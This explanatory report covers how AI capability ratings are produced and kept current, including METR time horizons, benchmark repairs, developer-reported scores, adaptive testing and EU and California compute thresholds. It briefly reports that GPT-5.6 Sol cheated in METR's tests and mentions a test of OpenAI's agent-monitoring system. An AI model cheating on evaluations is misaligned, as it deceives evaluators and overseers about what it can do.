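In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 of 22 September, METR (2026) used a much smaller set of tests, with five tasks over ten business days. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments. METR mainly wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. A few hard tasks can help answer a specific question like that, but they can't extend a trend that goes back to 2019.

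In its November report on Anthropic, METR measured the pace of progress with the company's in-house index, which has no upper limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the acceleration as 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that progress on well-defined tasks had become roughly twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

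An index with no upper limit avoids the 16-hour problem, but METR warned that this one covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. Infobae also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the result as they can with METR's public data.

METR's November update to the time-horizon chart added longer tasks, which allowed it to rate GPT-6 Astra. The model's horizon of about a working week was far beyond what the old suite could measure. Faisal gives a new doubling time of about 3.6 months, down from four months. This small difference does not show that progress has sped up, because the January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth with no change in the models.

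Kinniment and colleagues also tested abilities that are hard to score automatically. METR's staff judged AI evaluations that models had designed and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. If METR had mixed such tasks into the old suite, the horizons of the best models might have fallen without any model getting worse. Reporting the results separately shows more clearly that AI has improved quickly at checkable work but is still weak at work requiring judgement.

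An outside analysis supports the trend more than the individual ratings. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

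Errors of this kind barely affect the doubling time because they stretch or shrink most horizons by a similar factor, which shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Such an error could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

### How other maintainers have replaced or repaired their tests

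Other organisations have faced the same two problems and chosen different solutions. The table compares what happened to older models, old scores and trends.

| Test | What changed | Older models | Old scores | Trend across the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | New versions with different kinds of puzzles | Some models have taken more than one version | Visible under each version | Not comparable |
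| ARC-AGI-3 | Revised scores one month after launch | Rescored in the revised paper | Visible in the March paper | Comparable if all scores use the revised rules |
| FrontierMath | Corrected problems | Need scores on the corrected set | Visible as results on the original set | Comparable only on the same set |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI stopped supporting the test | No corrected scores from OpenAI | Visible, with a warning from Epoch | Ended |
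| Artificial Analysis index | New versions of the index | GPT-6 Astra has scores on two versions | Easily confused without a version number | Not comparable |

The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI tests, gives each new version its own scale. The original test uses visual puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places models in unfamiliar interactive environments and measures how efficiently they learn. A score of 30% on one version can't be compared with 30% on another, and the separate names make that clear. But this also means the scores don't form a continuous trend from the first version to the third.

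The foundation revised its ARC-AGI-3 scores in April, a month after the launch. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score in the March version of the foundation's paper, at 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in the April revision, at 0.50%. All the scores were so close to zero that the change of leader meant little. Rescoring is also easier soon after a launch, because few models have been tested and few people have quoted the results.

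ARC-AGI-3 may not stay useful for long either. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI declared the test saturated based on the higher score.

FrontierMath needed a different kind of repair because many of its problems contained errors. Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026 has 43 problems in Tier 4, down from 50. Epoch can check a model's stored answer against the new key if only the answer key was wrong, but the model has to answer the corrected question if the question itself was wrong.

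Rescoring old models matters because faulty problems don't affect all models equally. Suppose a fifth of a test's answer keys are wrong. An old model that can solve 10% of the problems loses about two points and scores 8%, while a new model that can solve 90% loses 18 points and scores 72%. The measured gap is then 64 points instead of 80. If the maintainers correct only the new model's score, the gap becomes 82 points. That error is small, but it would be large if the old model were nearly as strong as the new one, because the old model would still be missing almost as many points as the new one regained.

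SWE-bench Verified had both faulty and leaked tasks. In this benchmark, models fix problems in real software, and automatic tests check the fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks (16% of the benchmark), had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training.

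Bad tests lower scores and leaked tasks raise them, so a model that scores 80% could be excellent at programming, or it could be weaker and have memorized some of the tasks. Maintainers can repair the tests and rescore the saved code, but they can't remove what a model has memorized.

OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, and later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. Dropping a leaked test is reasonable, but dropping two in succession leaves no continuous record of how much OpenAI's models have improved at programming. Epoch AI marked SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" in September, which keeps the history available and warns people not to rely on it.

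The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes more often, and its versions are easy to confuse because they all give a single number under the same name. GPT-6 Astra had not become worse, but its score fell from 61 in one version to 53 in a later one, where it tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces a list of benchmarks that shows the index had reached version 5.0.1 by November. Comparing Claude Fable 5.2's 65 from that month with September's top score of 53 would suggest 12 points of progress, but part of the rise may come from the new version.

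GPT-6 Astra's two scores aren't enough to convert other models' scores from the earlier version to the later one. The later version might lower every score by eight points, or it might multiply every score by 53/61. A model that scored 30 on the earlier version would get 22 under the first rule and 26 under the second. Artificial Analysis would need scores for weaker models on both versions to choose between the two rules.

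### How an overlap run connects two versions

In an overlap run, the same models take the old and the new version of a test, so that the maintainers can work out how the two scales correspond. Suppose model A scores 60 on the old version and 52 on the new one, and model B scores 50 and 44. Ten points on the old version then correspond to eight points on the new one:

new score = 44 + 0.8 × (old score − 50)

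An older model scored 45 on the old version, and its developer has since withdrawn the model. The formula gives it a score of 40 on the new version, so it can stay in the series.

A straight line always fits two points, so checking the formula requires a third model. Model C scored 55 on the old version, from which the formula predicts 48 on the new one. Its actual score there is 49.

The extra point may be luck. The new version may also test somewhat different abilities, for example because it contains more programming tasks and model C is good at programming. Or the relationship between the two scales may not be a straight line. Testing model C several more times on both versions would show whether luck could explain the mismatch. If it couldn't, the maintainers need results from more models, preferably from different developers and with a wide range of scores.

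Until they have those results, they should mark the withdrawn model's 40 as an estimate. A line through models B and C alone would give it 39, and a smooth curve through all three models would give it 37. These values differ by more than the one-point mismatch because 45 lies below every score in the overlap run.

METR's old and new horizons show the same danger. One way to convert old horizons to new ones is to draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which went from 56 to 60 minutes, and GPT-5, which went from 138 to 214. This works quite well for o3, whose old horizon lies between theirs, predicting 125 minutes where METR measured 121. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose old horizon of 289 minutes is well above GPT-5's, it predicts about 607 minutes, while METR measured 320. The confidence interval for that measurement, 170 to 729 minutes, includes both values, but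 a chart that used the prediction would have shown nearly twice the measured horizon.

An overlap run can also separate the effects of two changes made at the same time. METR had replaced its testing software along with its tasks, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR then ran three models on the new tasks with both kinds of software, and the results were almost identical (116 and 119 minutes for o3). METR could therefore attribute most of the change in its ratings to the new tasks and to chance.

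The overlap run has to happen while the old version can still distinguish between models. On the original ARC-AGI test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored less than 1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. No formula could convert scores between the two versions when nearly equal scores on the old one correspond to such different scores on the new one. Models from the middle of the old scale would be more useful, provided they could score above zero on the new version.

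Maintainers also need to run old models before their developers withdraw them. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks while it still had access to them, using its old software because the new software wasn't ready. Both models therefore appear on the new scale, although nobody can test them again.

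## Can models be rated sooner without making the ratings less reliable?

An independent evaluator can publish a reliable score on the day a model is released if the benchmark has fixed answers and the evaluator has a tested method ready. Ratings that depend on long tasks, new software or studies of people take longer, and any early versions should be marked as provisional.

Evaluators can save time by testing a model before release, using the developer's own scores, running fewer tasks, or predicting scores that nobody has measured. Predictions and shorter tests tend to work worst for a model stronger than all earlier ones, which is the most important kind of model to rate.

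### Testing a model before its release

Early access lets an evaluator start sooner, although the evaluation takes just as long. If an evaluation takes three weeks and the evaluator receives the model two weeks before release, the rating lag falls from three weeks to one. With enough early access it falls to zero, as it did for METR's report on Claude Opus 5.5.

Government institutes have had such access since at least 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes agreements from August 2024 that gave the institute, a US government body, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before it came out that June.

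One risk is that the developer keeps improving the model after the test. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan notes that the first public GPT-4 did better than an earlier version on almost any standard benchmark, and that the November 2023 version did better still. A rating of the early version would have understated the capabilities of the model customers received. An evaluator can check for this by rerunning a small part of the test on the released version.

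The other risk is that the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that six companies signed a voluntary White House document later that month that included work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

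The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

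On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
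| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Roughly that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. The right to publish affects the speed of ratings as much as access does, because a first-tier evaluator can finish on time and still have to wait for approval to publish.

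OpenAI moved more slowly. In October it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, CNBC reported. It had also just fired three employees for how they handled sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

So far these commitments have led to more scrutiny of risks than faster ratings. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It also published a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents on 22 October. None of these placed a new model on a public capability scale. METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November, must have begun by about 20 August, before Amodei made his pledge.

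### Using the developer's own scores

Developers test their models before release, so their scores are available immediately. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with results from its own runs. It used the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Epoch's standard error |
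|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The Mistral figure came from a third party whose result the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is about one point, so chance could easily explain it.

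But the comparison can't detect small exaggerations. With standard errors of two to three points, the difference between a single developer's score and Epoch's would have to be about four to six points to be statistically significant. GPQA Diamond is also an easy case, because a test with only 198 multiple-choice questions leaves a developer little to adjust.

A developer can report every score accurately and still mislead by choosing which scores to publish. Chan gives examples from 2024. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published for GPT-4 a year earlier, although the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks both had taken. OpenAI announced GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, after prompting it to reason step by step. The rival models were not prompted this way, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% without the prompt.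 OpenAI also reported results on only six of the ten standard benchmarks Anthropic had used for Claude 3.

In an invented example, ten benchmarks, taken one at a time, would place a new model at 151, 153, 155 and so on up to 169 on an index, for an average of 160. If the developer publishes only the six results that place the model highest, the average is 164. That is four points too high, or about three months of progress at the recent pace, although every published score is correct.

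An index can avoid most of this error if its maintainers choose the benchmarks in advance and run the missing ones themselves. Until they do, a rating based on the benchmarks the developer selected is provisional, and publishing it immediately has little value if it mainly reflects what the developer wanted to show.

Other kinds of evidence from developers are harder to verify than benchmark scores. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey about the use of Anthropic's model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. Outsiders can't rerun a staff survey the way they can rerun a benchmark.

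### Running fewer tasks

Adaptive testing chooses each question based on how the model has answered so far, as some computerised school exams do. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of this kind called ATLAS. It first uses the answers of thousands of earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and how often weak models get it right.

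ATLAS starts by estimating a new model's ability at the middle of the scale. It asks one of the five questions that would be most informative about a model of that ability, updates its estimate after the answer, and repeats. It stops when the estimate is precise enough, but asks at least 30 questions and at most 500.

If lucky guesses play no part, the information a question provides is

information = *a*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)

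where *a* is the question's slope and *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. The information is greatest when the chance is 50%. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. With a slope of 1, an evaluator who wants a standard error of 0.3 needs 45 questions that the model has a 50% chance of answering, or 234 questions that it has a 95% chance of answering. Most questions on a fixed test are too easy or too hard for any given model, and an adaptive test leaves them out.

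The table shows the results for ATLAS at its strictest setting and for 100 questions drawn at random. The error is the average difference, in percentage points, between a model's estimated score and its score on all the questions.

| Benchmark | Questions used by ATLAS | Error with ATLAS | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
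| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Using 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 questions is a very large reduction, but 100 random questions give nearly the same error. Most of the reduction therefore comes from not running the whole benchmark, and choosing the questions carefully reduces the number by about a further 30% to 60%. ATLAS has a clearer advantage when Li and colleagues measure error on the ability scale, where it has lower error than the random sample on all three benchmarks.

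The bigger difficulty is that an indicator has to rate new models using questions calibrated on old ones. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. They calibrated the questions on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later models. Splitting the models by release date rather than at random raised the error in the score from 3.2 to 4.4 points and the error in the ability estimate by 50%.

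That test mixed strong and weak new models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) looked specifically at models stronger than those used for calibration, as new frontier models are. It fitted several methods to weaker models and applied them to the top 30%. All but one of the methods that rely on patterns in earlier results did worse than simply averaging the scores on a random sample of questions.

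*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that adaptive methods usually need calibrated questions, which a new benchmark may lack. With little data, a sophisticated method can be worse than a simple one. *cua-speedrun* (2026) chose 32 tasks from OSWorld, a test in which agents operate a computer, and tried to predict each agent's full score from the results of eight others. A method based on item response theory was off by 8.1 points on average, while a random choice spread evenly over easy and hard tasks was off by 5.1.

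Shorter tests preserve agents' rankings much better than their scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) kept only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had completed, which removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on most of the eight benchmarks studied. Across different tests of task selection, the best rank correlations with the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. But when agents used an unfamiliar harness, the best predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90%.

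*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) kept 40 tasks and 17% of the runs, and nearly 98% of pairs of models stayed in the same order. Almost any balanced selection of that size would have worked about as well. As with linking, a subset like this is good enough for choosing between two models that aren't very close, but not for measuring how far AI has advanced.

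Running fewer tasks also saves less time than money. The runs are only a small part of a METR evaluation, so cutting 90% of them would in theory save less than a day of running time, plus the staff time saved by reviewing fewer suspicious results. An adaptive test can take longer than a fixed one, because each task has to finish before the next can be chosen. If each task takes two hours, an adaptive test of 30 tasks takes 60 hours, while an evaluator with enough computers could run 300 fixed tasks at once in two hours.

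### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) predict a model's missing benchmark scores from the few that are known. They collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and built a method called BenchPress to estimate the rest.

BenchPress converts percentages to log-odds, so that a gain from 95% to 98% counts for more than one from 50% to 53%. It then estimates how strong each model is overall, how hard each benchmark is, and how each model departs from that pattern along two further dimensions. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points.

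BenchPress was also tested on simulated releases of 27 models that came out between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1. For each one, it was trained only on older models and given a few of the new model's scores.

| Known scores of the new model | Median error over all its scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The error falls partly because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, ten of the 25 errors are zero, and the median is the third-smallest of the other 15. With five known scores, it is the eighth-smallest of the other 20. The typical error for an unmeasured score is therefore larger than the table shows, especially in the last row.

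Predictions are also least reliable for ranking models with similar scores, and the leading models are often only a point or two apart. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that BenchPress put two models in the right order on a benchmark 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, but 84% of the time across all pairs that were not tied.

BenchPress can estimate which of its predictions are most reliable. For the fifth it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.83 points. These tend to be predictions for models that resemble earlier ones, on benchmarks with scores for many models. If a model has an unusual mix of abilities, no earlier model in the data closely resembles it, so the method predicts more typical scores than the model actually gets. It would miss a shift away from earlier patterns like the one reasoning models brought in 2024 and 2025.

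Adding predicted scores to an index such as Epoch's would make its ratings look more precise without supplying new evidence. If a rating is the average of five measured scores with independent errors of ten points, its standard error is 4.5 points. Adding 20 predicted scores and treating them as measurements would lower the calculated error to 2 points.

Predictions are more useful when an evaluator checks them against a sample. Suppose a method predicts that a model will complete 60% of 1,000 tasks. The evaluator runs the model on 100 of them, chosen at random. The method predicted 61% for those 100 tasks, but the model completes 70%. The evaluator adds the nine-point difference to the overall prediction and reports 69%. *CollabEval* (2026) uses a similar correction and calculates a confidence interval for the result. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026)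 predicts from earlier models' stored answers rather than their total scores, and matches the accuracy of an ordinary sample with as few as one-eighth as many new questions.

### What a quick test can miss

GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores from the same day. The ARC Prize Foundation got 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it works from. The first score is fairer for comparing Astra with other models, while the second shows what Astra can do with software designed for it. An evaluator with time for only one harness would have reported either that Astra scored well below the maximum or that the test was saturated.

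On other benchmarks, the differences are smaller but still important. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, changing the prompt and the randomness of the answers made no statistically significant difference for one of OpenAI's open models. A same-day score is therefore safer to rely on for a question-and-answer test than for a test of agents.

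Early scores can understate a model's capabilities because the best harness for it may not exist yet. An evaluator who reuses the harness built for last year's models may be measuring how well the new model works with that older software.

Faulty hosting can also lower early scores. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosting companies and found empty or cut-off answers, rate limits and ignored settings. One company ran a model at the same reasoning effort no matter which of three levels Epoch requested. The hosts were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than the established Qwen3. Such bugs usually disappear over time, but evaluators want to test new models right away.

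A fault of this kind can change a ranking. Suppose a model would score 85% on a benchmark, but its host cuts off 8% of its answers at random and the evaluator marks those wrong. The score falls to 78.2%. With the benchmark slope of 0.169 from the earlier linking example, the model's rating falls by 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index.

Comparing their score with the developer's can help evaluators find such faults. If an evaluator gets 70% on GPQA Diamond and the developer reports 85%, sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, and the evaluator should look for a bug before publishing.

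Rushed evaluations can also produce scores that are too high. A model may have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or the questions may have leaked. Since early scores can be too high or too low, an evaluator can't correct them by adding a fixed amount.

Even a correct score may be a poor guide to how a model performs in ordinary use, and earlier access and shorter tests don't fix that. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the specific setting of the test.

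### Evidence that takes months

Some evidence takes time to collect whatever the evaluator does. In a forecasting test, a model estimates how likely future events are. If the questions cover the next three months, nobody can calculate the full score until those months have passed. Questions about the past can be scored immediately, but the model may have learned the answers in training or may find them online. Questions about next week can be scored soon, but they only test short-range forecasting.

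Collecting new human baselines is also slow, but an evaluator can reuse each baseline for every later model. Collecting them therefore delays a rating only if it starts after the model is released.

A randomized trial, which compares people who are given access to a model with people who aren't, can't start until the model exists. One trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory biology ran from June to August 2025 and was published in February 2026. At the recent pace, the frontier moved about ten points on Epoch's index in the eight months between the trial's start and its publication.

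The researchers could perhaps have published sooner, but not before August. A quick benchmark could not have replaced the trial, because a model's answers to biology questions don't show whether a beginner can carry out the work with its help. The result is still good evidence about models from mid-2025, and it needs to be reported with that date.

### Which ratings can appear on release day?

The answer depends on the evidence and on what the rating claims.

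| Rating | On release day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent score on a benchmark with fixed answers | Publish with a margin of error | The method is settled, and the evaluator can repeat the test |
| Agent score with a standard harness | Publish as a result for that harness | Better elicitation may raise it |
| Index value based on the developer's scores or only a few benchmarks | Provisional | The choice of benchmarks may have raised it |
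| Predicted score | Provisional, and kept out of the index | It contains little new evidence about the model |
| Time horizon | Publish only if early access left time to review cheating, otherwise wait | A few long tasks can decide the result |
| Level on an expert scale such as the OECD's | Provisional at most | Experts need evidence on the whole level |
| Effect on people's work, or forecasting ability | None | The evidence does not exist yet |

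A provisional rating can be useful if its margin of error is smaller than the difference its readers care about. An error of four index points makes it impossible to say which of two leading models is better. The same error matters much less to a reader whose indicator is a year old, because the frontier moves about 15 points a year.

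## What happens when laws and safety decisions rest on an old rating?

A law or safety policy that relies on an old rating can leave a powerful model under rules written for a weaker one. Lawmakers in the European Union and California foresaw this and wrote update procedures into their laws, but in July 2026 the EU's main threshold still had its original value. A regulator can partly make up for a known lag by acting before a rating reaches the level of concern, but only while progress is fairly steady.

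### A threshold that developers can check before training

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission, the EU's executive, can use indicators and benchmarks to judge this. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer.

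Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, give a simple estimate for this number:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each token) on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula is accurate enough for most models.

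Training compute is a weak indicator of what a model can do in any particular field, but it has no rating lag. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, and such runs usually last two to four months. The Commission can therefore learn about a model well before anyone could test the finished version. For this reason, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny.

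The disadvantage is that the relationship between compute and capability changes. Reasoning models gain ability by doing more computation when they answer, which the training total leaves out. Developers also train models on material that other models generated. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Regulators can do that only with a capability indicator that covers the newest models, so they still need current ratings even with a compute threshold.

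### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new legislative process. The European Commission's *Recital 111* mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an adjustment.

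Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. An ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a fixed threshold would miss new models that have it. But Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold meant to catch only the most advanced models has to rise.

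The Act's definition favours the second aim, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Erben and colleagues agree and recommend a threshold of 10²⁶, reviewed twice a year. They want it to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator with limited staff to examine properly. They also describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run.

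At the growth rate they report, the largest runs grow tenfold every 17 to 20 months. A threshold of 10²⁶ would therefore become outdated about a year and a half after the present one did. An automatic threshold would avoid this, but it would also release each model from the extra duties once the frontier had moved far enough ahead, even though it was as capable as before. That is reasonable if people have built defences in the meantime, as Erben and colleagues suggest they may. For a risk without such defences, the threshold should stay where it is or fall.

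### Why the EU's number has stayed the same

The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold. Its copy of Article 51, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ and shows no amendment to it.

The Commission was under pressure to raise the threshold. In July 2025, the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission would tell member states in September about its plan to update it. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. That November, the industry group CCIA complained that the Commission's proposed changes to EU digital law had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025).

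The Commission's internal priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update and that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the following months. The package became law in July without changing the threshold.

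Even a quick decision would take months to have an effect. Under the procedure reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. After it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can enter into force sooner only if both say they will not object. At 15 index points a year, the frontier moves 3.75 to 7.5 points during the objection period alone.

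The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*) lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Commission can amend this list by delegated act too (myctrl.tools, *Article 52.4*). But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given the designation criteria low priority for the year.

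A panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a formal alert. These alerts should catch dangerous models below the threshold, but the process was barely in operation more than two years after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members took up their posts only in June 2026 and were still working out the scope of their first projects on 23 November.

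A direct measure of capability could eventually serve some of the threshold's purposes. One report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal component analysis, the method behind Epoch AI's "Claudiness" article, to extract a common capability measure from a diverse set of benchmarks. This would be closer to the Act's subject than a count of operations is. But saturation, leaks and linking error would then affect a legal classification, and a provider facing costly duties would have good reason to dispute a difference of two points.

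### Deadlines in the Code of Practice and in California

The EU's Code of Practice has firmer deadlines. Providers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories are presumed to comply and have less paperwork. For each model with systemic risk, they give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

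The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a better evaluation method can all undermine it. When a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The first exception is sensible because the model is the same, but its rating can still become outdated if users find better ways to elicit its abilities. The signatory then has to notice this itself, because no deadline requires it to check.

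California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers could tell in advance that a definition covers them and whether outsiders could verify it. The legislature would still have to amend the law for any change to take effect.

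| Rule | Item to update | Timing | Further delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | When necessary | Usually three to six months for objections |
| Code of Practice | A model's risk report | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models | Time to complete the assessment |
| SB 53 | Definitions of covered models and developers | Recommendations every year from 2027 | Time to pass an amendment |

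The Commission can change its number by itself but has no deadline for doing so. California needs a new law to change its number, but its deadline at least makes inaction visible, because the department will have to issue a public report in January 2027 even if it recommends no change.

### When developers test their models again

AI companies also make safety decisions under their own policies, which they can change without anyone else's consent. Any comparison of these policies therefore applies only to the versions compared, and should give their dates.

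| Policy | What triggers a new assessment | Longest interval | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | The regular risk report, or release of a significantly more capable model | Six months between risk reports | Yes, if internal models add significant risk |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | A new frontier model, a major change in how a model is deployed, or an unexpected rise in capability | None | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier |
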